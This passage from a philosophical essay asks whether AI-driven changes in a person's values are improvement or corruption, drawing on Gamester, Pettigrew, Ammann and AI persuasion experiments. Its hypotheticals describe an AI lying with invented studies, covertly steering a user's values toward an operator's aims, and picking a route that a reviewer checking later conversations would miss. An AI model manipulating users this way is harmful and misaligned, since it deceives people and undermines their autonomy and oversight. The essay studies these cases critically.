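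The verdict depends on E being a dead end. Suppose E's norms also approved of getting to know the people Ines used to help, which would add an arrow from E to B. E would no longer be a stable point, every outlook in the set could reach D, and it would be determinately correct that strangers matter. Ines would then be mistaken at E, by standards she still held there. One approved way back is enough to change the result, so anyone who suspects a change of values has gone wrong should look for one.

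Without that arrow, the first theory has the awkward consequence that the status of p, indeterminate for Ines at A, becomes determinate merely because she has moved to E. The calculation above starts from A, but once she is at E, her improvement set contains only E, which favours not-p.

### Pooling the reasonable outlooks

The same problem arises between two people whose improvement sets favour opposite answers. On the first theory, each must conclude that the other is the one who is mistaken, and this is Egan's charge of smugness. Gamester takes the charge seriously and thinks earlier replies to it fail.

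Lenman sees no point in calling his distant aliens wrong, since we will never have to live with them. But they only happen to be far away, and they might turn up on Earth. Horgan and Timmons point out that it can be reasonable to keep one's opinion when an equally competent person disagrees. Gamester answers that one should still allow that the other person could be right, which Egan argues the quasi-realist cannot do.

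His criticism of Ridge concerns the dropped pen. A pen that would fall could perhaps not fall, but it makes no sense to say that it could both fall and not fall. For Ridge, his own judgment is mistaken only in possibilities where it does not survive improvement, so he cannot say that it could be both stable and mistaken. He can say this about other people's judgments, so the asymmetry between his own judgments and theirs remains.

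Bex-Priestley was willing to accept the asymmetry, and Gamester thinks he was half right. If someone is less informed, less sensitive and less coherent than I am, I have a principled reason to think she is open to errors that I am not. But suppose she is better informed and I am more coherent, and my norms do not determine which of these matters more. Then her outlook is no worse than mine by my own norms, and the only reason left to prefer mine is that I hold it.

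He solves this by pooling the improvement sets. With two people, a judgment is determinately correct only if both sets favour it, and if each favours a different answer, the matter is indeterminate. He then extends the pool to all reasonable outlooks. He is inclined to count an outlook as reasonable if he judges it no worse than his own, but he realizes that he could be wrong about this, since it is a normative judgment like any other. He therefore leaves this question to inquiry too. An outlook's whole improvement set enters the pool, which he calls W*, if W favours the judgment that the outlook is reasonable. It is determinately correct to believe that p if and only if W* favours p.

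According to Gamester, this makes the smugness objection hard to state, because a critic would have to name a reasonable outlook that the theory leaves out. If she has a good argument that the outlook is reasonable, the theory's defender ought to accept that it is, and his improvement set then supports including it. This reply works against a critic who shares his norms of argument. But if someone's norms have deteriorated, there may be no approved step that would lead her to accept a good argument.

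Pooling does help Ines. If, at E, she still counts her earlier outlook as reasonable, her pool again contains all five outlooks, and whether strangers matter is indeterminate both before and after the change.

### Does too much become indeterminate?

If every lasting disagreement between reasonable people makes a question indeterminate, there may be no determinate answers about abortion, euthanasia or the death penalty. Gamester replies that disagreements of the relevant kind may be rare, because it must be impossible for approved steps to bring the two people together. A disagreement doesn't qualify just because they never in fact agree, or even because they could go on improving forever without agreeing. Reasonable, intelligent people think it is permissible to eat meat, and he suspects that each of them has overlooked something or lacks some sensitivity, so that proper reflection could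 change their minds. If he didn't think so, he would be less sure of his own view.

He adds that if such disagreements are common, moral inquiry has a serious problem whatever theory one holds. A realist would have to conclude that many reasonable people can never reach the truth by inquiry, and that any of us might be among them. It seems to him no worse to call the matter indeterminate. In the later paper he points out that anyone who thinks this leaves too much indeterminacy can propose a stricter test of which outlooks are reasonable.

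Computer models of reflective equilibrium give some reason to doubt that paths rarely divide. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, simulated agents who adjust their commitments and a theory to each other. Each adjustment aims at a high total score, which gives a weight of 0.55 to how well the theory accounts for the commitments, 0.35 to how systematic the theory is and 0.10 to how close the commitments stay to the initial ones. When two adjustments score equally well, the program picks one at random, so paths from the same starting point can divide. Freivogel found that the process increases agreement but does not lead to a unique result. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* describes another model, in which every agent is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and finds it surprisingly difficult for a community to settle on a small number of equilibria.

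Neither model represents real moral outlooks. Freivogel's sentences are variables without content, linked by randomly generated arguments, and the scoring rule never changes, whereas a person's higher-order norms can change. But since branching occurs even in this simple setting, it is harder to assume that people, who care about real things and can also revise their standards, will nearly always have a way to return to agreement.

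Indeterminacy might also make a disagreement less stable. If people ought to suspend judgment on questions that have no determinate answer, Ines could improve on E by giving up her denial and on D by giving up her old conviction, so neither would be a stable point. The question would remain indeterminate, but nobody who recognized this would stay at either extreme. Gamester leaves open whether people ought to suspend judgment in such cases, since picking a side may also be permissible.

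### When someone else chooses the branch

Gamester does not discuss manipulation, so what follows is an inference from his definitions, and he might not accept all of it.

In FALSEHOOD, Ines thought she was becoming better informed when she was becoming worse informed. Whether a step is better by her standards depends on the actual facts, not on whether she approves of it, so reading invented studies is not an approved step unless the change made up for it in other ways, for example by making her much more coherent. If learning the truth would now restore her concern for strangers, and no further approved step would prevent her from returning to it, her improvement set favours that concern and her denial is determinately incorrect. If learning the truth would not restore it, the change was still defective, but whether her new value is also mistaken depends partly on which outlooks she could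 have reached from A by honest steps, since the AI may have lied to bring her to one of them.

STEPS may have the shape of the five-outlook graph, as Daniel's two reading orders did. The AI only has to suggest that Ines examine her motives before she learns more about the people she helps. The suggestion is sensible and meets her norms, and every later step is also better by the standards she has when she takes it. The AI therefore decides whether she ends up at D or at E, even though every step passes her own test. Since it is indeterminate whether strangers matter, her denial that they do is not determinately incorrect, so on this theory her new value is not mistaken. It is not determinately correct either, so the AI cannot claim to have helped her see the truth.

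The AI's influence in this example is all in the first step. Once Ines is at C, a completely fair adviser would bring her to E just as surely. Someone who checked only the later conversations, where her values visibly change, would find nothing wrong. The AI also needs more information than Ines has, because it chooses between B and C based on where each branch ends. She can compare A with B and A with C, but she cannot see what lies beyond them, so her own choice between B and C would be close to random.

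TIDYING may involve a similar fork, because Ines becomes more coherent whichever of her two values she loses. In Freivogel's simulations the program breaks such ties at random, but in TIDYING the outcome depends on what the operator wants.

The theory can distinguish RESCUE from STEPS without assuming that decency is better than bigotry. Perhaps the bigot could still reach decency from every outlook that approved steps could lead him to, much as Gamester suspects that every defender of eating meat could change her mind. His improvement set would then favour decency, and his bigotry would have been determinately incorrect before the AI said anything to him. The AI would have affected only the route he took. It is hard to know whether real bigots are like this. If no approved steps lead some of them out of bigotry, their own improvement sets favour bigotry, and one could call them mistaken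 only by leaving them out of the pool.

### A norm against being steered

Ines may have a higher-order norm that the theory has so far ignored. Suppose she thinks a change in her values is worse if someone arranged it for a purpose he kept from her. This would seem to block the path to E, but Gamester suggests treating an outlook as simply a set of judgments. On this view, if Ines would make the same judgments at C whether she got there through her own reflection or the AI's steering, she would have the same outlook either way, and a norm that ranks outlooks could not rank one route above the other.

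This seems easy to fix by letting each point in the graph include how the person got there. The step from A to C under the AI's guidance then fails Ines's test, whether or not she knows about the guidance, because the AI's purpose is a non-moral fact. She could still have reached C by herself, so E stays in her improvement set and it remains indeterminate whether strangers matter. Her change of values was therefore corrupted, by a standard she held when it began, but the value she ended up with is not mistaken. This is a plausible description of STEPS, but a bigot with the same norm could then say that RESCUE corrupted him.

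An influencer might try to remove the norm first. He could persuade Ines that a confident person doesn't mind where a good idea came from, and wait until she agrees before he suggests anything else. But if he arranges this change of mind for his own hidden purpose, it violates the norm too, because she still holds the norm when she changes her mind. The change is therefore not an improvement by her lights unless her other norms outweigh this one. However, she might give up the norm after thinking about it alone. An influencer who waits for that can then steer every later step, and each step can still be better by her lights.

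The pool is easier to corrupt. If the AI also leaves Ines thinking that her old outlook was childish and not worth taking seriously, then at E her pool of reasonable outlooks will contain only C and E. Both lead to the denial that strangers matter, so that denial becomes determinately correct.

Strangely, this can even affect the verdict for the earlier Ines. Suppose that at D she would be tolerant and count all five outlooks as reasonable, while at E she would count only C and E. An outlook enters the pool only if A's improvement set favours the judgment that it is reasonable. Since D and E are both dead ends, she must judge it reasonable at both. The pool contains only C and E, because at E she would dismiss the other three. So it is determinately incorrect that strangers matter, even for the Ines who has not yet spoken to the AI.

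Gamester says he is committed to thinking his own present outlook reasonable, so he could stipulate that a person's starting outlook always belongs in the pool. All five outlooks would return to the pool, and the matter would again be indeterminate for Ines at A. But the stipulation would not help her once she is at E, because her starting outlook would then be the one the AI gave her.

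## Telling improvement from corruption when the standards change too

It is hard to judge Ines by her own outlook because she has had two. If someone had described the whole six months of STEPS to her before they began, she would have called the change a corruption, but afterwards she calls it growing up. The man in RESCUE also reverses his judgment. While he was a bigot, he would have said that the AI was going to make him soft and disloyal, but he is grateful to it once he has become decent.

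Most people side with the earlier Ines and the later man because they value concern for strangers and dislike bigotry, but a bigoted observer would side with the later Ines and the earlier man. A standard that does more than reflect the observer's own values needs a way to decide whose judgment counts without first looking at the values in question, or it must rest on some other difference between the two changes.

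### Whose approval counts

The simplest rule is to judge a change by the values the person held before it. Under this rule, STEPS is corruption however thorough the AI was. But RESCUE is a counterexample, because the bigot did not want to become decent, so the rule counts his improvement as corruption. The rule also implies that a friend corrupts someone by talking him out of a cruelty he is fond of.

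The opposite rule gives authority to the later values. A version of it is popular in debates about nudges. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, takes this to mean that a nudge is legitimate if the person would be glad of it afterwards, given all the evidence, plenty of time and no irrational habits of thought.

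The test works well when a reminder helps someone do what she already wanted to do. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein 2017) distinguishes such cases from ones where the nudge itself produces the later preferences. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein 2025) adds that the test gives no unique answer for life-changing experiences, because people might be happy with their choices either way. If the AI had spent six months deepening Ines's concern for strangers, she might have been grateful for that too.

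Pettigrew imagines someone who prefers to remain child-free but knows that, if he adopted, he would come to love the child and prefer life as a parent. A government that nudged him into adopting would pass the test, even though it pushed him towards an end he did not have. In a worse case, Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at around forty, and the risk will be gone in three months. If she conceives now, she will love that child, be glad she did it and not wish she had had another instead, but that is a bad reason to conceive now. The later Ines's gratitude is no better as a defence of STEPS.

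Asking the later person can still help. Pettigrew points out that we should ask whether she is glad that someone nudged her, as well as whether she is glad of the choice she made. Ines may love her new life and still resent how the AI led her to it, if she still thinks that nobody should shape her values without her knowledge. The later-values rule fails once the influence has changed that opinion too.

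A rule that accepts a change only if the person favours it both before and after approves some bad changes and rejects some good ones. It does protect the man who wants to remain child-free. But Pettigrew describes another man who values both lives highly and likes the idea of parenthood slightly more. If he adopts, he will value his life very little, yet he will think that life without the child would be even worse. He therefore favours adopting both before and after, although he could have had a life that he valued far more. The rule rejects the bigot's change for the better, because he would have said no beforehand. He and Ines each object at one time and approve at the other, so the rule treats their changes alike.

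A more promising rule judges the change only by the values the person kept throughout. The bigot's reform gains support if he always prized fair dealing, and Ines's new indifference loses support if she has never stopped admiring the aunt who nursed refugees. This rule fails in TIDYING, where the AI removed one of Ines's two competing values. The one she kept, her interest in cultivating herself, gives her no ground for complaint. The AI's choice of which value to remove also helped determine the standard by which she would judge the removal.

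### Cut off from one's own past

Change over time is a particular problem for constructivists, because they derive a person's reasons from her standpoint, and her standpoint can change. Greif illustrates this with Alex, a former member of the Ku Klux Klan who now deeply regrets joining. If Alex is right to regret it, it seems he had conclusive reason not to be a member. A constructivist can accept this if Alex was misinformed about other races, or if he already held values such as kindness and equality that counted decisively against his racism. But if he had the facts right and held no such values, constructivism implies that he had no reason to leave the Klan at the time and that his regret today is a mistake.

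Greif thinks the same is true of the future. Someone who is going to change radically cannot correctly judge his later self by his present standards, so he cannot legitimately set long-term goals about what sort of person to become. Greif calls this evaluative shortsightedness.

Greif seems right about the past, since a constructivist cannot say that the well-informed Klansman overlooked a reason he had. But he seems too quick about the future. A constructivist can still say that Alex now has reason to be horrified by what he did and to make amends, because these reasons follow from the standpoint Alex has today. Greif considers a similar reply, that Alex's regret only demonstrates his present values, and answers that its defenders must explain why regret appears to concern the past. Perhaps they can, since people also regret harm for which they do not blame themselves. But Alex will probably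 want to say that he should have known better, and a constructivist can't agree with that.

Decisions about the future are different because the present person makes them. When Ines wonders whether to continue talking to the AI, her reasons come from her current standpoint, which includes her concern for strangers and presumably a wish to keep it. A constructivist who knows where the conversations lead can tell her that she has strong reason to stop without claiming that the later Ines will be mistaken.

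Another of Greif's objections is that it can be hard to tell whether a value has changed at all. A smoker values his health enough to have decisive reason to quit. He knows this, but says "To hell with it!" and keeps smoking. He may be failing to live up to his values, which is a mistake on Street's view, or he may have just changed them, which is not. Greif knows of nothing in constructivism that could distinguish the two. Guilt might be a clue, since a man who wakes up ashamed of last night's cigarettes probably still cares about his health. But in STEPS the AI may have begun with Ines's wish to feel less guilty about a free evening. As the guilt faded, her lapses would gradually have become expressions of a new value, and no one, including Ines, could say on which evening this happened.

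Greif also argues that a mistake can make itself correct. Suppose someone wrongly concludes that one of her values does not fit the others, and drops it. Her reasons now follow from whatever is left. After another mistake or two, she may have quite different reasons, all of them correct for her. Something similar could happen in FALSEHOOD if Ines adjusted her friendships, plans and opinion of herself to fit what the invented studies had led her to think. By the time she learns the truth, her indifference may withstand scrutiny in light of everything else she values. Greif doubts that anyone could take reasons with such a history seriously.

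### Giving every self a vote

One could give weight to both the earlier and the later person instead of choosing between them. Pettigrew has been unable to decide for more than a decade whether to adopt a child, partly because he expects parenthood to change what he values. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) proposes that someone facing such a decision should choose on behalf of all her past, present and future selves, much as a government chooses for citizens who want different things.

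Each self assigns a utility to an outcome, which is a number for how much that self values it. The outcome's overall score is a weighted average of the utilities assigned by the selves who exist in it:

$$U(o) = \sum_i \alpha_i \, u_i(o), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

Here $u_i(o)$ is the utility that self $i$ assigns to outcome $o$, and $\alpha_i$ is that self's weight. If the person is unsure what an option will lead to, she multiplies each outcome's score by the probability she now gives it and adds the results.

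The average handles the case of a man who would be an unhappy parent well. In Pettigrew's example, he currently gives parenthood 128 and a child-free life 120, but as a parent he would give parenthood only 12. If his present self has three times the weight of his future self, parenthood scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99. The child-free life scores 120, because his values would not change if he stayed child-free. So he should not adopt, even though he prefers adopting now and would still prefer it as a parent.

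The happy parent now gives parenthood 8 and a child-free life 12, but as a parent he would give parenthood 128. With the same weights, parenthood scores 38 against 12, because his future score is high enough to outweigh his present preference even with a quarter of the weight. Pettigrew's final test allows a nudge if the weighted scores favour it both before and after, so he concludes that the government may nudge this man to adopt. This result is more surprising, because Pettigrew had introduced the same man to show that being glad afterwards does not make a nudge legitimate.

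Suppose the earlier Ines gives 8 to keeping her concern for strangers and 2 to losing it, while the later Ines gives 1 to keeping it and 9 to losing it. Both have equal weight. After the change, someone trying to settle the disagreement fairly might let each of them score both lives, but under Pettigrew's rule only the selves who exist in a life score it. If Ines keeps her concern, the self who would have given that life 1 never exists, and her later self presumably still gives it 8.

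| | Both Ineses score both lives | Only selves who exist in a life score it |
|---|---|---|
| Ines keeps her concern | (8 + 1) / 2 = 4.5 | (8 + 8) / 2 = 8 |
| Ines loses it | (2 + 9) / 2 = 5.5 | (2 + 9) / 2 = 5.5 |

If the earlier and later Ines both score both lives, the life without the concern comes out ahead. Before the conversations, only the earlier Ines existed, and she scored keeping the concern 8 and losing it 2. The AI changed the result by producing the later Ines, whose scores favor losing it.

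Pettigrew's rule prevents this particular result, since keeping the concern wins by 8 to 5.5. But the protection has a limit. If the later Ines gave her new life more than 14, its average would exceed 8 and the change would win. So an AI that left her fairly content would fail the test, while one that left her ecstatic would pass. The happy parent's 128 has the same effect, and nothing in the average distinguishes love for a child from an enthusiasm that somebody engineered. (Goldstein, who applies the method to designing AI systems that let people change their goals, suggests penalizing what he calls utility sweetening.)

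The utilities must also be measured on one scale. Pettigrew compares ignoring this to averaging the earth's temperature from Celsius readings in one hemisphere and Fahrenheit readings in the other. Someone who has learned to talk about everything more passionately may not value anything more than she used to, and it would be hard to tell from her answers whether she does.

The weights raise a further difficulty. Pettigrew thinks people normally ought to give every self some weight, and more to a past self whose sacrifices now benefit them, but nobody has to give any weight to a self whose values she considers morally abhorrent. The reformed man in RESCUE can therefore disregard the bigot he used to be. But the bigot could also have disregarded his future self, since he may have found the idea of befriending people he despised equally abhorrent. In that case the change fails Pettigrew's test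 for improvement, which requires a favourable result at both times. One could reply that only the bigot's values really are abhorrent, but that reply relies again on the observer's approval of the result.

The same exemption could help the AI. Given the numbers in the table, even the later Ines should conclude that keeping her concern would have been better, unless she gives her earlier self less than a seventh of the weight. But if the AI also taught her to find her old values repulsive, she could give that self no weight at all.

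In addition to using averages, Pettigrew considers someone who has not yet decided how much weight her future selves deserve, but who would decide against the change if she thought about it. He thinks it would be wrong for a government to nudge her into the change, because an actor with great power over people's lives would be shaping what they want. The nudge wouldn't violate her autonomy, at least if autonomy only requires people to endorse their ends after reflecting on them and on how they acquired them, because she would endorse hers afterwards. The objection about power might also apply to a company whose AI talks to millions of people, but it applies to RESCUE as much as to STEPS.

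### Progress without moral facts

Theories of moral progress offer another approach, because many of them examine the change itself rather than who approved of it. Their usual examples are large social changes such as the abolition of slavery. Albersmeier's *The Concept of Moral Progress* (2022) discusses several attempts to explain such changes without moral facts.

Jesse Prinz, a relativist, thinks much of the appearance of progress is trivial. People always seem to have better values than they used to, because they embrace their present values and not their old ones. This is true of the later Ines. Prinz thinks that one set of values can still be better than another by standards outside morality, such as consistency, stability and fit with the facts. Fit with the facts often favours RESCUE, since bigots tend to believe false things about the people they despise. But a bigot can be well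 informed and not care, and then his old values may do as well as his new ones by all these standards. Ines's new values may also do as well as her old ones.

According to Albersmeier, Catherine Wilson takes anti-realism about science as her model. Supporters of a better scientific theory can convince their colleagues that it is superior, and Wilson thinks we can recognize moral progress in a similar way, through narratives that make sense in only one direction. For example, if a town began to let women speak at its meetings, then after ten years of hearing them argue about drains and schools, the townspeople would find it hard to go back to believing that women cannot understand public business. A story in which the town returned to its old opinion would probably involve force or forgetting. For other moral claims, people can tell an equally good story in either direction, and Wilson thinks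 that such claims are probably neither true nor false.

This separates the two cases, at least in their most likely forms. Suppose the AI's small steps led the bigot to work alongside people he had avoided, and he found that they worried about their children and rent as he did. It is hard to imagine him learning to despise them again just by getting to know them better. Ines's story is easy to reverse. A generous woman might discover how much of her giving came from guilt, and a self-absorbed woman might discover how little attention she had paid to anyone else. Each could describe this as seeing more clearly. Under Wilson's test, RESCUE would then count as progress and STEPS as neither progress nor decline, which resembles Gamester's verdict on the five outlooks.

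But recruits to hateful movements also say that somebody opened their eyes. We can often answer that what they "saw" is false. If they have made no factual mistake, however, we have to decide whether a man who stops feeling sympathy for his neighbours has learned something or become callous. A listener who already shares his contempt may find his story convincing.

Charles Taylor is not an anti-realist, but anti-realists can borrow his proposal that a change is a gain if it removes an error, for example by clearing up a confusion or by pointing out something relevant that the person had overlooked. Nobody has to know the final truth about values to apply this test. It works well for FALSEHOOD, where the AI added errors, and for a bigot who gives up a false belief. But the AI in STEPS may also have removed an error, if Ines had mistaken guilt for compassion. She still knows that strangers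 are in need, but she denies that their need is relevant to what she should do. Critics will say that she is overlooking their need, but anyone who calls this an error is judging the content of her new value.

Philip Kitcher compares morality to a technology. As Albersmeier describes his account, humans invented moral rules to deal with what Kitcher calls altruism failures, in which an individual fails to help a group member whom it is inclined to help in other situations. These failures disrupt group life, and rules that reduce them are an improvement in roughly the way a better tool is. Kitcher defines moral truth in terms of progress, so a moral claim counts as true when it corresponds to a rule that further progress would be unlikely to replace.

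Of these accounts, Kitcher's distinguishes the cases most clearly without depending on whether we like the result. If the bigot and the people he despises share a town, his contempt causes quarrels and prevents cooperation, and his reform solves a problem that anyone could observe. The verdict on Ines is less clear, because the strangers she used to help may live on another continent and belong to no group of hers. Moreover, on a literal reading of Kitcher's definition, she commits an altruism failure only while she is still inclined to help these people in some situations. Once she becomes completely indifferent to them, there is no failure to remedy.

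Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell object that Kitcher ties morality too closely to its original function. People can ask whether a rule that keeps the peace within their group is a good one, and they have extended moral concern to animals, which does little to help humans get along. Albersmeier finds Kitcher's account unsatisfying for this reason. Kitcher also says societies look for ways of "eliciting preferred behavior on as many occasions as possible", and an AI that quietly adjusted everybody's values until they stopped quarrelling might be very good at this. If the only test is whether people get along, it is hard to see how Kitcher could object.

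Hanno Sauer argues that people already agree about their most basic values. Albersmeier notes that Sauer uses this agreement against realists, who might otherwise welcome it, because it may be too uniform to result from tracking independent facts. If Sauer is right, an anti-realist could use the shared values as a standard. The bigot presumably already valued fairness and loyalty, and he went wrong about whom they covered. This standard doesn't change when one person's values do, and an observer can apply it without consulting his own preferences. But people who share a list of values can still rank them differently. Concern for others and personal development would probably both be on the list, and people can give each some place in their lives while living very differently. Ines may have violated the standard by giving strangers no place at all. If she had only moved them from first place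 to last, the standard would give little basis for judging her.

Arruda (2016), in *The Varieties of Moral Improvement*, argues that constructivists need an account of moral progress at least as much as realists do. She defines moral progress, at a minimum, as the opportunity to discover the moral facts and act on them, whether or not those facts depend on people's minds. Constructivists must also explain how people can come to be motivated by the right kind of moral judgment, so Arruda thinks they have to explain progress as people aspiring to become better moral agents, and not merely as one set of values replacing another. She compares the views of Street, Korsgaard and Carla Bagnoli and concludes that only Bagnoli's, which concerns practical reason, can fully explain progress in this way.

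On Bagnoli's Kantian view, attitudes such as respect press people to reach conclusions that they can justify to other rational persons. This suggests a way to judge both cases. The bigot could not have justified his contempt to the people he despised, and after RESCUE he no longer has to. Ines could justify her extra spending on music lessons to somebody in need, but it would be much harder for her to justify the claim that this person's need is no reason at all to help. By this test he improved and she declined. The verdict is independent of an observer's fondness for generosity, but it assumes that everyone owes others such a justification. The bigot denied that he owed it to some people, and Street would say that nothing in the nature of valuing forces him to accept that he does.

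### The realist explanation of progress

Realists think they have a simpler explanation of why values seem to improve. Michael Huemer argues that societies have moved towards broadly liberal values because people came to know moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. According to Leffler's (2023) summary of Huemer's view in *Contingency, Sociality, and Moral Progress*, some people, perhaps moral experts, first grasp these truths by intuition, and the rest mostly learn from one another. Albersmeier thinks gradual convergence is stronger evidence for realism than mere agreement would be, because it looks more like learning.

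If Huemer is right, STEPS and RESCUE differ in a way that no observer's attitudes could remove, because the bigot in RESCUE moved towards the truth and Ines probably moved away from it. An observer also has some evidence for this besides his own approval. Many kinds of bigotry have lost support in societies with very different histories, so the bigot moved in the same direction as others have. The evidence about Ines is weaker, since no similar trend shows how much of their lives people should devote to strangers.

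Leffler accepts that moral progress has occurred but thinks other causes explain it better. People pick up the opinions of their group and avoid those of rival groups. They trust snap judgments that reflect local prejudice, and they say things in public to make a good impression and then come to believe them. Even careful reasoning often only removes inconsistencies, which an egoist can do as well as anyone. None of these processes reliably leads to moral truths of the kind Huemer believes in, which have no causal effects. Social learning does not help either, because people pass on falsehoods as easily as truths. A child who has heard that the midnight wind is a ghost howling can go outside and check, but no one can check a moral intuition in a comparable way against facts that have no effects.

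Leffler argues only against realists who think that moral facts cause nothing and that people know them by intuition. A realist who identifies moral facts with natural ones could say that they help explain why values change. For instance, if the injustice of slavery consists partly in what it does to people, then it helped cause enslaved people's resistance and so helped end slavery. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the realist's evidence about Ines and the bigot much like everyone else's. The realist would point to the harm that bigotry does and to the strangers who no longer receive Ines's money, as would an anti-realist who cares about these things.

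Melis Erdur, whom Albersmeier discusses, doubts that realists gain anything in an argument by adding that the moral facts are on their side. If someone showed us that an independent moral reality made genocide right, we would not accept genocide, and we should not. Erdur concludes that people defending a moral view should give their strongest reasons and leave such a reality out of it. A realist who wants Ines to care about strangers again would therefore do better to tell her about the strangers than to appeal to moral facts.

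The convergence in values that Huemer points to is still the realist's most distinctive evidence, but it supports the realist explanation only if people reached similar values largely independently. A hundred witnesses who have all spoken to the same person provide little more evidence than one. If millions of people discuss what matters in life with the same AI and gradually come to agree, their agreement may show only what the AI was steering them towards.

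## Standards proposed for AI influence on human values

An AI that talks to millions of people could move their values in the same direction, but only if talking to it can change people's values at all. Researchers have shown that AI can change what people think about policies and what they do with small amounts of money. They have much less evidence on whether it can change what people value for its own sake.

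### Opinions, donations and values

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI systems with several kinds of human persuader across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first experiment, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

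The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They moved people 8.3 points further than the control chat did, and the AI systems moved people another 4.6 points. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

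The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers restricted the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to participants' sense that their partner had lied, so someone in Ines's position in FALSEHOOD could not count on noticing false claims.

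In another of the experiments, which is closer to her case, participants talked to an AI or a professional canvasser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

These are real donations, but they don't show that anyone's values changed. The researchers had instructed the AI to explain what a donation achieves, so a participant who gave more may have cared about children just as much beforehand and changed only her belief about whether her money would help. The policy ratings are ambiguous in the same way, since someone can come to support a policy because she now expects it to shorten hospital waiting lists. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, listening or their partner's values did no better than those who relied on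 facts, which also suggests that much of the persuasion came from information.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on policy attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the conversation. The researchers had considered whether the AI's long, fast replies left people too little time to think of objections. Attitudes formed with little thought tend to fade faster, so the AI's effect would then be expected to fade faster than the humans'. Instead, the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did. The researchers conclude that the consequences outside the laboratory may depend on how often people talk to AI. A single 15-minute conversation gives little evidence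 about the effect of having such conversations for six months.

Other experiments concern influence that people do not notice. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, describe one by Vicente and Matute, in which participants classified medical images with help from a biased AI. After the researchers removed the AI, these participants still made more errors than those who had never had its help. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, participants wrote about whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant that favoured one side. Their posts and the opinions they gave afterwards leaned towards that side. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their own view, and 30% when it contradicted it.

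These experiments, too, measured errors and opinions. Buijsman and colleagues postulate from such evidence that repeated use of AI also changes people's values. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which AI changed people's moral stances. This is closer to evidence of value change, but a person can change her mind about a moral question without changing her values, because she has learned something about the consequences.

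A better test would be to tell participants some weeks later which claims were false and see whether the new attitude disappears. If it survived, that would be some evidence that a value had changed, though people also hold on to beliefs after learning that the evidence for them was bad. It is reasonable to think that AI can change values, as friends, books and employers do, but nobody will know how easily until someone runs such experiments over months.

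### Whether the person could have changed course

Nora Ammann has proposed a standard for influence that does change people's values. In her 2023 workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, she argues that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how people's values change.

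Ammann takes the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it refers to procedural properties of institutions. In her account, the legitimacy of a value change likewise depends on how it came about. She avoids asking whether the new value is good, because a change in someone's values also changes the framework they would use to answer.

Both of Ammann's examples end with someone loving jazz. In one, a man who fell asleep at a concert suspects he is missing something, so he listens attentively for several weeks and gradually comes to appreciate the music. In the other, a woman joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. Ammann thinks most people would see a morally important difference between the two cases that doesn't depend on the merits of jazz.

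She explains the difference by self-determination, which depends on how far people directed the process themselves and how far they could still slow, stop or redirect it. The man began because he had an inkling of something valuable that he could not yet appreciate, which the philosopher Agnes Callard calls a proleptic reason, and he could have stopped listening at any time. The woman may have gone to her first meeting freely, but the cult's methods then exploited her psychology.

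Ammann also discusses someone who becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommendation system keeps showing them videos about it. Nobody coerced this person, but they never set out to explore jazz, and the company's interest in keeping viewers watching influenced which videos appeared. Ammann finds the case ambiguous. She treats legitimacy as a matter of degree and presents self-determination as a starting point, not a complete account.

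She thinks that preventing a legitimate value change can also be wrong, so an AI that only preserved everyone's values would not satisfy her. She borrows C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse, in which an explicit measure narrows what people pay attention to. Students who learn to care about grades may stop noticing whether a subject interests them, and then they have no chance to discover that grades left something out. An assistant that recommended hobbies based only on a person's existing values could have a similar effect.

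One drawback of Ammann's standard is that it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could somehow take part in the change and back out of it. The requirement that a person be able to stop at any moment also seems too strict. A gambler who wants to stop caring about winning, but expects to lose his nerve, might enter a clinic that he knows will not let him leave for a month. He gives up the ability to change course, yet he seems to be determining his own values about as fully as anyone can. A defender of the standard could reply that he exercised his self-determination when he chose to enter the clinic, but she would then have to assess the whole process, not only whether he could leave on a given day.

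The internal standard here is the person's own choice about how her values develop. An AI can influence that choice while leaving her free to stop. In STEPS, Ines could have ended the conversations whenever she liked, but this protected her only as long as she knew where they were leading and wanted to avoid it. If an independent reviewer had sent her a monthly summary of how her answers had changed, it might have alarmed her in the second month, and she could have stopped, but by the fifth month she might have been pleased by the same figures.

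So being able to change course requires knowing what the course is, and this ability matters most at the beginning. Even then, an AI could start by persuading Ines that she wants a guide. People choose teachers, therapists and religious orders partly to become different, and Ammann's standard should allow this. But it would be hard to tell whether Ines had chosen her guide or the guide had caused her choice.

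### Shifts that nobody notices

Buijsman and colleagues are concerned with changes that a person never gets to accept or reject. They divide autonomy into competence and authenticity. Someone is competent if she has abilities such as memory, planning and self-control, and authentic if her motives and values are really her own. They focus on single domains, so a doctor could lose authenticity in her medical decisions and keep it elsewhere.

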